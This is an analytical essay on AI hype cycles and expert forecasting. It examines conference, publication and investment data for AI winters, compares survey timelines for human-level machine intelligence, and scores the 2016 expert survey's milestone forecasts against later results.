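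The recent growth is still real. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, expected 13,500 people in 2019, more than eight times its 2012 attendance, while IJCAI had 3,015. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* calculates that total attendance at large conferences grew 3.76-fold between 2011 and 2019. After 2019, the series no longer measures the same thing. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) combines in-person and online attendance, and an earlier edition attributes a 2021 spike at one conference to its having gone virtual.

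Paper counts show no sign of a cycle, but the only one here that covers both winters is weak evidence. *A brief network analysis of Artificial Intelligence publication* (Li, Liu and Deng, 2013) found 610,051 AI papers, going back to 1940, in the database of the IEEE, an engineers' association. It reports that yearly output grew exponentially and that events in the field hardly affected it. The printed growth formula must contain a mistake, because it would give about 5 × 10³³ papers for 2013. A good overall fit also doesn't rule out a dip. If output grows by 10% a year, the 1975 total is under 3% of the 2013 total, and halving it would not visibly worsen the fit.

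Other publication series start too late to show either winter. According to the AI Index (2017), the yearly number of AI papers had grown more than ninefold since 1996, but computer science papers as a whole had grown sixfold, so AI's share rose by only about half. The measured growth also depends on how AI papers are defined. According to ICT.Moscow's *AI Index 2019*, a summary of the 2019 edition, peer-reviewed AI papers slightly more than quadrupled between 1998 and 2018.

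*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers 13 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024 and finds faster growth after 2015. A trough in the data does not always mean that research slowed. Output in one subfield appears to fall in 2012, the year of deep learning's breakthrough in computer vision, because the relevant conferences did not meet that year. The number of authors peaked in 2023, but one lower year is not enough to establish a decline.

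If Li and colleagues are even roughly right, research activity did not fall when attention did. Researchers can keep publishing through an AI winter, particularly under other labels, so news coverage can go through a cycle even if research does not.

### Was 2022–23 a winter?

The AI Index's investment series comes from Quid, a company that keeps a database of deals, and runs from 2013 to 2025. "Private investment" means venture capital and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. "Corporate investment" adds mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. The latest edition, the AI Index (2026), gives these figures in billions of dollars:

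| Year | Private investment | All corporate investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.4 | 360.7 |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 253.3 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 253.0 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 581.7 |

Private investment fell by 22% in 2022 and by another 8% in 2023, which put it 28% below its peak. It passed that peak in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025. The wider measure fell further, by 44%, and did not recover until 2025. But more than half of that fall came from mergers and acquisitions, which dropped from $175.4 billion to $82.3 billion. When one company buys another, most of the money goes to the previous owners, so a fall in takeovers does less harm to research than a fall in new funding.

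The drop in deals can fairly be called a slump, but it wasn't a winter. Funding fell for only two years, compared with about six in each of the traditional winters, and total corporate investment in 2023 was still nearly twice its 2019 level. Interest must also fall in a winter, and conference titles suggest that it didn't. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the number of titles on language models rose from two to 72 between the 2023 and 2024 conferences.

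Someone looking only at investment at the end of 2023 would have seen two years of decline and could reasonably have announced a bust. Hanson's remark in November 2022 that the boom was past its peak was correct by this measure for about a year. It is unclear how much of the decline had to do with AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which tends to reduce investment in new companies of every kind, so a proper test would compare AI's funding with that of all other start-ups.

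The recovery was concentrated in generative AI and very large deals. Generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, received $170.9 billion of private investment in 2025, and 28 deals exceeded $1 billion each. Without generative AI, private investment would have been about $174 billion, still above the 2021 peak.

No investment series connects this slump to the earlier winters, and a single curve joining the available figures would mostly show the shift from government to private funding. A table in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes twentieth-century AI as government funded and today's as investor funded. The AI Index (2026) puts US government contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion for 2013–2024 combined, against $285.9 billion of private American investment in 2025 alone. For the expert systems boom, Senator cites estimates of about $1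 billion of commercial investment in 1985.

### Why seventy years are too few

A thirty-year cycle would have completed only 2.3 turns between 1956 and 2026, and most of the series cover much less than that.

| Series | Years | Highs and lows | Thirty-year cycles covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles (Fast and Horvitz) | 1986–2016 | High around 1987, low in 1995, rising from 2009 | 1.0 |
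| Large conferences (AI Index) | 1984–2019 | Fast growth after 2012 | 1.2 |
| IEEE papers (Li and colleagues) | 1940–2013 | None reported | 2.4 |
| Papers at 13 conferences (*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*) | 2000–2024 | False low in 2012 | 0.8 |
| Investment (AI Index) | 2013–2025 | High in 2021, low in 2023, new high in 2025 | 0.4 |

Astronomers have met this problem before. In 2015 a team reported, from about ten years of observations, that the brightness of a quasar, the bright core of a distant galaxy, rose and fell every 5.2 years. *False periodicities in quasar time-domain surveys* (Vaughan, Uttley and colleagues, 2016) re-examined the claim and found that random variation explained the data far better than a regular wave. Vaughan and colleagues then simulated "red noise", random variation in which slow swings are larger than quick ones. Some of the simulated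 series looked periodic, usually with only 1.5 to 2.5 cycles in the data, about as many thirty-year cycles as would fit into the history of AI. They also found that even a perfectly regular wave was hard to tell from noise with fewer than two cycles, and fairly easy with about five. *Supermassive Black Hole Binary Candidates from the Pan-STARRS1 Medium Deep Survey* (2019) also warns that red noise easily imitates a period over about three cycles, especially when observations are sparse and uneven.

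Attention and investment probably behave somewhat like red noise, since each year's level starts from the last. The comparison is limited because only one or two in a thousand of the simulated series passed the test for a smooth wave by chance. But the astronomers had searched about 250,000 quasars for a likely candidate, and nobody has shown that interest in AI would pass such a test.

A simpler calculation suits a short list of booms. The gaps between the main texts in Chauvet's three rounds of criticism, 23 and 30 years, differ by seven. Suppose that three peaks had fallen at random, and independently, in a period of 70 years. The chance that their two gaps would differ by seven years or less is

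1 − (1 − 7/70)³ = 0.27.

If we also require peaks to be at least ten years apart, as separate booms would be, the chance rises to 36%. Near-equal gaps are therefore unremarkable, even before we account for the choice of which texts and dates to count. With six peaks in 150 years, the chance that all five gaps would be within seven years of one another is below 1%, with or without the ten-year minimum. A series starting in 1956 would not cover 150 years until 2106.

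The winters fit a regular cycle worse than the peaks do. By the traditional dates, they began in 1974 and 1987, only 13 years apart. A thirty-year cycle would put the next winter in 2004 if counted from 1974, or in 2017 if counted from 1987. No recognised winter began in either year, and in 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A rising trend with two irregular dips describes this history at least as well, without assuming a fixed period.

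If Chauvet's peaks are regular, interest should be low around 2033 and peak again around 2048, whereas irregular dips could come at any time. A peak around 2048 would not prove that the cycle is regular, though. If peaks came at random, once every thirty years on average, there would still be a 21% chance of at least one in the seven years around 2048, so a peak then would favour the regular cycle by at most about five to one. Researchers would also have to define a peak beforehand and be careful about subtracting the upward trend, because Vaughan and colleagues warn that removing trends creates more false periods.

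Old newspapers would allow a quicker test. Hanson's list goes back to the 1820s, and two centuries would hold almost seven thirty-year cycles. Researchers could sample paragraphs about machines from every year since then and ask readers who do not know the dates whether each one expresses a fear that machines will replace workers. This would avoid the problem of changing vocabulary that affects a search for "AI". If newspapers from the 1850s and the 1880s, where Hanson's list has a gap, rarely expressed this fear, a thirty-year cycle would be very hard to defend.

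## Surveys of researchers and of the public

Several groups have surveyed AI researchers about what they expect. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted 19 surveys since 1972 on when machines would reach human level or something close to it.

### The surveys in order

In 2011, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published *How Long Until Human-Level AI?*, a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. The median answer was a 50% chance that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2040. People who attend such a conference already take AGI seriously, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general expect.

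For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, first published in 2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a survey to 549 people in 2012–13 and got 170 replies (31%). They asked about HLMI in its easier sense, a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person. The median estimate for a 50% chance of HLMI was around 2040 to 2050. The largest group of respondents had again attended AGI conferences.

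To deal with this problem, Grace and colleagues wrote in 2016 to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Of 1,634 researchers, 352 replied (21%). Their combined answers put the chance of HLMI, now in the strict sense of every task, at 10% within 9 years and 50% within 45 years, or by 2061. The 50% date for full automation of labor was 122 years away, in 2138. A wider range of specialists gave similarly late dates for HLMI when Toby Walsh asked them an almost identical question in 2017, with medians of 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists.

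Zhang and colleagues repeated the survey in 2019 with 2,652 authors from the same two conferences. They received 524 replies (20%), of which 296 contained usable forecasts, and the 50% date was 2060. But the new question required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An easier target should have an earlier date, so the nearly unchanged result may reflect a small shift towards later forecasts. They also asked the 2016 respondents the original question again. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people that could be chance.

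The research group AI Impacts returned to the 2016 questions in the summer of 2022. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that rewording the questions in 2019 had made much of that year's data hard to compare. In 2022, 738 people replied (17%), and the 50% date for HLMI was 2059. The next round, in October 2023, used nearly identical questions but covered six publication venues instead of two, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 replied (15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the date for HLMI had moved to 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous round, and the date for full automation from 2164 to 2116.

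AI Impacts collected answers for a fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, a long delay in this field. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation. The organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues surveyed.

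The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists who answer new questions every month, alongside members of the general public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the panel's latest dates for AGI, defined as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median date, assuming this happens, was 2050.

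That assumption makes the date look earlier than it is. Multiplying two medians is rough, but 80% times 50% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the overall chance must reach 50% after that year.

| Asked in | Source | Answers used | Response rate | Event | 50% date | 50% date for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel | 21 | – | Passing a Turing test | 2040 | – |
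| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–50 | – |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 | 21% | HLMI | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 296 | 20% | 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 | 17% | HLMI | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | AI Impacts, via Portfolio | 1,580 | 10% | HLMI | 2042 | 2098 |
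| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Standing panel | – | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | – |

In the last two rows, the researchers of 2024 dated HLMI eight years earlier than the panel of 2026 dated AGI. We would expect HLMI to come later, because it includes plumbing and nursing, which the institute's definition of AGI leaves out. The reversal may be partly because the institute requires the machine to outperform about nine in ten professionals, and partly because its panel includes economists. Either way, we can learn little about whether opinion has changed by comparing dates from different surveys.

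A poll from October 2026 gives a much earlier date on much weaker evidence. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. Of these, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years. AGI here meant only a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. More than half (52.4%) also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of all respondents said this and also thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years.

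### What the public expects

Members of the public tend to give earlier dates than researchers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They described machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, similar to those in the 2019 researcher survey. The median respondent gave this a 54% chance of happening by 2028, about thirty years before the date by which researchers gave it a 50% chance.

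Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues asked American adults a similar question in 2023 for *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024). The median answer was that AGI was two years away, or around 2025. Whether the public was right depends on the definition of AGI, but GPT-5 scored only a little over half that year on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part test.

On more concrete questions, though, the public expects less progress than the experts do. Portfolio reports that the public forecast less progress on 71% of the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. For 2030, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours, and the public's median was 10%. Perhaps people picture an impressive machine when asked about "almost all tasks" and their own office when asked about "working hours". If so, the early dates in public polls are a poor guide to what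 people expect to happen to their jobs.

### How the wording changes the date

Researchers' answers also change with the wording of the question. The organisers could measure this effect because they randomly assigned respondents to different versions.

The largest gap is between the forecasts for HLMI and those for full automation of labor, which were 77 years apart in 2016, about 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Grace and colleagues asked most respondents about HLMI and a separate group about occupations, so the gap can arise without any respondent contradicting himself. But both groups were random samples of the same profession, so the profession as a whole has no single date for when human workers will lose their advantage over machines. The 2024 organisers still find it unclear why the gap is so large.

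The same problem appears in forecasts about a single job. In 2016, respondents who had studied in North America expected HLMI in 74 years but expected AI researchers' work to be automated in 124. HLMI covers every task, including AI research, so it should not arrive before AI research is automated. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine a machine doing "every task" than one doing their own job.

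Survey answers also depend on whether the question asks for the year by which an event reaches a given probability (the fixed-probabilities version) or for its probability within a given number of years (the fixed-years version). A consistent forecaster's answers to the two versions would match. In 2019, however, Zhang and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities version produced timelines 57% shorter. At that rate, if people asked the fixed-years question put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 40 years away, similar people asked the fixed-probabilities question would put it about 17 years away. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the organisers average the two.

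Researchers from different regions also disagree. In 2016, those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. Graduates of Chinese universities said 28 years and graduates of American ones 76. They disagreed much less about nearer events, and both the Asian and North American groups expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in a little over ten years. Zhang and colleagues found timelines 49% shorter among the Asian graduates in 2019, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they also controlled for the version of the question. By contrast, neither seniority nor citations predicted a researcher's answer in 2016. If expertise pushed people towards one answer, we would expect the most experienced and most cited researchers to be closer to it.

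### From many answers to one curve

The dates from 2016 onwards in the AI Impacts series are not medians in the ordinary sense. Each respondent gives three points, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to these points, choosing from a family of curves called gamma distributions. Such a curve has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ, and they pick the values that make the squared distances between the curve and the three points as small as possible. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's fitted probability that the event has happened by year t, the combined curve for N respondents is

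F(t) = (1/N) × Σ Fᵢ(t).

The published date, 2061, is the year in which F(t), researchers' average probability that HLMI will have arrived by year t, reaches 50%. This does not mean that half of them expect HLMI before 2061.

Zhang and colleagues instead combine the answers by taking the median of everyone's k and the median of everyone's θ and drawing a single curve from them. Suppose, for example, that three researchers have curves of the simplest gamma shape (k = 1), which reach 50% after 10, 30 and 200 years. The average of their curves reaches 50% after 31 years but takes about 350 years to reach 90%, because the third researcher's curve rises so slowly. The median parameters give the middle researcher's curve, which reaches 50% after 30 years and 90% after 100.

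Real answers behave in much the same way. The median method makes the curve steeper but hardly changes its middle, so the 2016 survey's 50% date moves only from 2061 to 2058. The choice of method therefore affects the dates for a 10% or 90% chance more than the 50% dates, which are fairly stable.

Fitting a gamma curve also assumes that the event will eventually happen, because every such curve approaches 100%. It therefore cannot properly represent the view of a respondent who thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI will never arrive. Fitting the individual curves and combining them both require judgment, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and a headline that gives a single year leaves all of this out.

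### Who replies, and whether their answers mean anything

In the 2024 round, nine out of ten invited researchers did not reply. If those who did are unusual, the dates could misrepresent what researchers as a whole believe. Katja Grace, who has led all four AI Impacts rounds, answers this and other objections in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025). She writes that the 2023 response rate of 15% is typical or high for a survey of this kind. She cites an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the predicted rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A similarly large survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

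A low response rate doesn't bias the results if the people who reply resemble those who don't, and the organisers have tried to ensure this. They write to every author they can find at the chosen venues, send many reminders and pay respondents about $50 each, according to Grace. In 2016 they compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In 2023 women replied at about two-thirds of the normal rate, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier than others, so correcting for this would make the forecast slightly earlier.

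Grace also considers whether people drop out when they dislike the questions. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so dropouts could have caused little bias. She also does not think that people already worried about AI dominate the results. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or not at all gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe as everyone else, 5%.

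These replies are strong on risk, which most critics have focused on, but weaker on dates. The 2023 invitation avoided mentioning danger, but it said the survey was about "the future of AI progress", so researchers with strong views about how fast AI is moving knew they would get a chance to express them. A full reply would also need to compare the dates given by people who had and had not thought about the subject.

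Researchers who expect HLMI by a certain year might be twice as likely to reply to a survey as those who expect it later. If half of the replies then gave that year or an earlier one, only a third of the profession would expect HLMI by then. Comparing the citations and seniority of respondents and non-respondents wouldn't necessarily reveal this difference. Bias on that scale could make the survey's date several years or even decades too early, but it could hardly produce a date of 2042 if the profession expected HLMI to take centuries.

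Other critics accept the sample but object to the answers. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the 2023 round "a very large survey full of contradictions". Grace does not deny that wording changes the results, but replies that the organisers found these effects themselves in earlier rounds and have kept asking every version so that readers can see them. Keeping the old questions also helps track opinion over time, since a biased question can still show a change if its bias stays roughly the same.

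That defence works for changes in opinion but not for the dates themselves. When two versions of a question produce dates half a century apart, at least one date must be far off, and we cannot find out which by averaging them.

The most basic objection is that researchers have no way of knowing. Grace and colleagues raised it themselves in 2016, citing a long-term study in which political experts predicted events less well than crude extrapolation did. They gave three reasons for hope:

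- progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over long periods;
- an average of many people's forecasts usually beats the forecast of one person picked at random;
- many of the survey's 32 milestones would fall due within ten years, so anyone could check them.

Only the last of these directly tests AI researchers. Grace wrote in 2025 that she saw "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". She defends them by arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the stated guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. This is a reason to collect the surveys and take the spread of opinion seriously, but it is not evidence that a 50% date of 2042 is more accurate than one of 2061.

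### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The surveys can show how opinion changes over time. The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years closer between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for full automation moved 48 years closer over the same period.

The organisers had widened the pool from two venues to six in the meantime, which may explain some of the change. It cannot easily explain why the 2024 round's date for HLMI was another five years closer, because that round drew on the same six venues.

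Researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away. The forecast fell to 37 years in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. These results don't fit the view that researchers are always optimistic by the same margin, with human-level AI always the same number of years away. If that were true, the predicted date would move back by one year every year.

A more careful version is that the true date is always later than the predicted one by some fixed amount. If we add 40 years to researchers' predictions, the 2022 survey's date for HLMI becomes around 2100 and the 2023 survey's becomes 2087. The two dates stay 13 years apart whatever number we add, so they can't both be right. Someone who holds this view has to accept that researchers either became much more optimistic in the fourteen months between the surveys or learned something.

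The first possibility fits Hanson's argument, as he could say that researchers get carried away in a boom like everyone else and that a chatbot that amazed the public also amazed them. The surveys can't rule this out, because learning and excitement would both have moved the forecast date in the same direction.

There is a second reason to be cautious about treating the shift as pure learning. People who make full use of what they know should not be able to predict which way their next estimate will move, because they would already have adjusted for it. In the AI Impacts surveys, the estimated date for HLMI has moved closer in every round since the first. Three moves are too few to prove anything, and they could reflect progress that was repeatedly faster than expected. But if the next few rounds also bring the date closer, that will begin to suggest that researchers adjust too slowly and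 that their current estimate is still too late.

A slump would help to show whether researchers' forecasts follow progress in AI or the mood surrounding it. If investment and news coverage fell while AI kept improving at the same rate, researchers would leave their dates roughly unchanged if they were following progress, but push them back if they were following the mood. AI Impacts has not yet been able to run this test, because all three of its survey rounds from 2022 onwards had taken place by December 2024, and the 2022–23 slump in deals coincided with the greatest excitement about language models up to that time.

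## How the milestone forecasts of 2016 came out

Grace and colleagues collected forecasts for the 32 milestones between 3 May and 28 June 2016. For 20 of the 32, the combined forecast gave at least an even chance of success within ten years, a period that ended in June 2026.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would not expect all 20 to have happened by 2026. A milestone with a median of 9.6 years has only slightly more than a 50% chance of happening within ten years. Suppose the 20 nearer milestones had an average chance of 65% of happening by 2026, and the other 12 an average of 25% (both figures are invented). The forecaster should then expect 13 of the nearer group and 3 of the rest to have happened. A simpler check is whether about half of the milestones arrived before their own median dates.

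The medians are also rough because each respondent saw only a few of the milestones. Between 24 and 52 people answered each question, with 24 answering the one about the computer game *StarCraft II*.

### Sixteen forecasts

Respondents predicted when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Nobody outside the labs can observe this directly, so the table uses public results. It counts each median forecast from the end of May 2016. "Late" means that no system had publicly met the description by the median date. "About on time" means that one first did so in the two years before that date, and "early" means more than two years before.

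| Milestone | Median (years) | Median date | Earliest system that arguably met it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play new *Angry Birds* levels better than the best people | 3.0 | Mid-2019 | None by that date | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | Early 2020 | Pluribus, July 2019 | About on time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 5.6 | Early 2022 | None by that date | Late |
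| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players at least half the time | 6.0 | Mid-2022 | AlphaStar, late 2019 | Disputed |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 7.8 | Early 2024 | Whisper, September 2022 | About on time |
| Translate as well as a fluent but untrained person | 8.0 | Mid-2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 | About on time |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 | Mid-2024 | Codex, 2021 | Early, but disputed |
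| Assemble any Lego set with general-purpose robot hardware | 8.4 | Late 2024 | None by that date | Late |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 8.8 | Early 2025 | Agent57, March 2020 | Early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 | Early 2026 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Early |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 11.4 | Late 2027 | Song generators, 2025 | Disputed |
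| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 11.8 | Early 2028 | Not settled | Not due |
| Beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as they have | 17.6 | Early 2034 | Not settled | Not due |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 33.0 | Mid-2049 | Not settled | Not due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 | Early 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | Early |
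| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 43.4 | Late 2059 | An unreleased OpenAI model, September 2026 | Early if the results hold |

Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2016 survey, accepted the poker and Atari results. Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University's program Pluribus beat top players at Texas hold 'em, though it never entered the World Series of Poker. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark for Atari games. Most of the other successes are judgment calls based on what developers published about their own systems. Whisper is OpenAI's speech recogniser, and Codex was its early model for writing code.

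Ten of the sixteen median dates have passed. Machines met six of those ten milestones in time and missed three, and *StarCraft II* could be counted either way. Both of the physical tasks that have come due were late. The third miss was *Angry Birds*, which the researchers expected before anything else on the list. It needs no robot, only a player that can work out how a tower of blocks will fall. Perhaps no large lab tried it, in which case we can't tell whether the task was "feasible" all along.

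### Mathematics, decades early

The Putnam is an annual exam of twelve problems for North American undergraduates, and most entrants score close to zero. In 2016 the researchers thought a machine had an even chance of matching the best entrants by about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best student scored 90.

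The problems had been public for almost a year, so the model could have seen solutions, and it could use far more computing than fits into a six-hour exam. But these objections would change the verdict only if they still held two decades from now. Other evidence also makes a fluke unlikely. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems with known answers, the best AI score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

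Whether the milestone for mathematical research has been met depends much more on its wording. A machine must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that are publishable in top journals, and it must also come up with those theorems. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar Millennium Prize. Todd notes that nobody has yet formally validated the result and that doing so could take several years. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned, according to the news site The Next Web, that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

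If most of these results hold, the model routinely proves publishable theorems. But the milestone also includes "generating the theorems to prove", and mathematicians had already posed the problems the model solved, so a strict referee could withhold the milestone for that reason alone. Under the survey's definition of "feasible", the question is whether OpenAI could get its model to propose theorems too within a year. That seems likely, since the model can already prove hundreds of them.

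The two referees disagree about whether the milestone has been met, but they could easily agree that the forecast of 2059 was too late. Even if the milestone isn't met by the strict referee's standard until 2040, the forecast will have been off by 19 years.

### Laundry, late

The researchers gave laundry folding an even chance by the start of 2022, about 28 years before the Putnam. Their order was wrong.

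The obstacle was speed, since by 2016 robots had already folded towels and shirts, but very slowly. *SpeedFolding*, a 2022 paper by researchers in Berkeley and Karlsruhe, described a two-armed robot that could pick up a crumpled garment, smooth it and fold it in just under two minutes on average, many times faster than earlier robots. A shop worker who takes 20 seconds to fold a T-shirt would still be about six times as fast.

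The definition of "feasible" gives the forecast an extra year, since a lab that could have done the job in January 2022 might not have shown it until January 2023. Robots were still too slow even with that extra year. One could read "laundry" more generously to mean identical T-shirts laid flat, which a special-purpose machine can fold quickly, but store employees also fold jeans, hooded sweatshirts and whatever customers have left in a heap. On the other hand, the milestone, unlike HLMI, sets no limit on cost, so a million-dollar robot that folded as fast as a store employee would meet it.

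So the choice of interpretation could affect how far off the forecast was, but it can hardly make the date right. Robots have improved since, and several companies have released videos of them folding clothes. A short video of a robot folding one pile does not show that it can keep pace through an eight-hour shift.

### When the wording decides

Whether some other milestones were met can depend on a single clause. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in *StarCraft II* in 2019, above 99.8% of ranked players. But the milestone requires beating the best players at least half the time, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a fuller wording in which the AI must do so "given a video of the screen". AlphaStar received much of its information as data from the game, such as the positions of units, and did not have to recognise them in a picture. Someone who cares mainly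 about strategy would say the milestone was met almost three years early, but under the full wording it was not met by the forecast date. Zhang and colleagues did not include it among the milestones achieved by January 2022.

The Python milestone has a similar problem. Codex could write a tidy sorting program in 2021, but under the milestone's wording the system is "given only" a description of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, a standard method. Codex had learned from a vast amount of public code, which must have included thousands of copies of quicksort. It qualifies if "given only" refers to the request, but not if the phrase also covers its training data, because then it had effectively been shown the answer. In 2016 the researchers were probably thinking of a program that works out the method from the examples, and no large language model is a clean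 test of that.

The essay milestone requires work that would "pass plagiarism detectors". In 2016 these detectors looked for passages copied from existing texts, and language models seldom copy at length. Teachers now also have detectors for AI-written text. GPT-4's essays sometimes fail those, but they can pass the plagiarism detectors, and the milestone was about copying.

The song milestone is hard to judge because it requires a song "good enough" for the Top 40, not one that reached it. In November 2025 a track by Breaking Rust, an act whose music was generated with AI, led *Billboard* magazine's chart of country song downloads. A few thousand sales are enough to top that chart, so leading it is much easier than reaching the main Top 40. Many human songs that are good enough for the Top 40 never reach it for lack of promotion, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that an obscure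 AI song was one of them. The forecast is also unclear, because the answers depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who were asked for a date gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance, while those who were asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of 27.5%.

Most of the game milestones that have proved hardest for machines limit how much they can practice. According to the survey, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. An Atari milestone requires a machine to outperform human novices on half of all Atari games after only 20 minutes of play, and its median forecast date was early 2023. EfficientZero, a 2021 system known for learning quickly, trained on two hours of play per game. Agent57 had passed the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020, but with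 unlimited practice.

### Two earlier scorings

In the first published check, Zhang and colleagues found that two of the milestones, poker and Atari, had been met by 1 January 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied that about 3.92 would be met by then, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7, so two was low but unremarkable. Zhang and colleagues added that several other milestones might already have been feasible.

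Their check also shows that some of the medians depend heavily on how the answers are combined. Their median method barely changed the 2016 date for HLMI, but it moved the Atari date, which rests on 38 people's answers, from early 2025 to late 2033. Agent57 was therefore either five years early or more than thirteen years early, depending on the method.

Levermore, who was not on the survey team, made the fullest check in a February 2023 blog post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. To allow for the year in the survey's definition of "feasible", he compared what labs had publicly achieved by then with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. A check a year earlier had found two met, but Levermore read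 the milestones more generously, and ChatGPT had come out in the meantime.

Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.19 for the forecasts. When he made every forecast 1.5 times longer or shorter, the score worsened to 0.26 or 0.27, so the researchers seem to have judged the overall pace about right. When he randomly assigned the forecasts to the wrong milestones, the score was 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest.

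A duller comparison is less flattering. Suppose that someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks had given all 32 the same chance, 28%, which also implies about nine successes. With 10 successes, that person's score would have been

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 = 0.22.

The researchers' 0.19 is only a little better, and the copy of Levermore (2023) on AI Impacts' main site gives 0.21, which is practically the same. So in 2023 there was decent evidence that the researchers could predict how many milestones would be reached, but very little that they could predict which ones.

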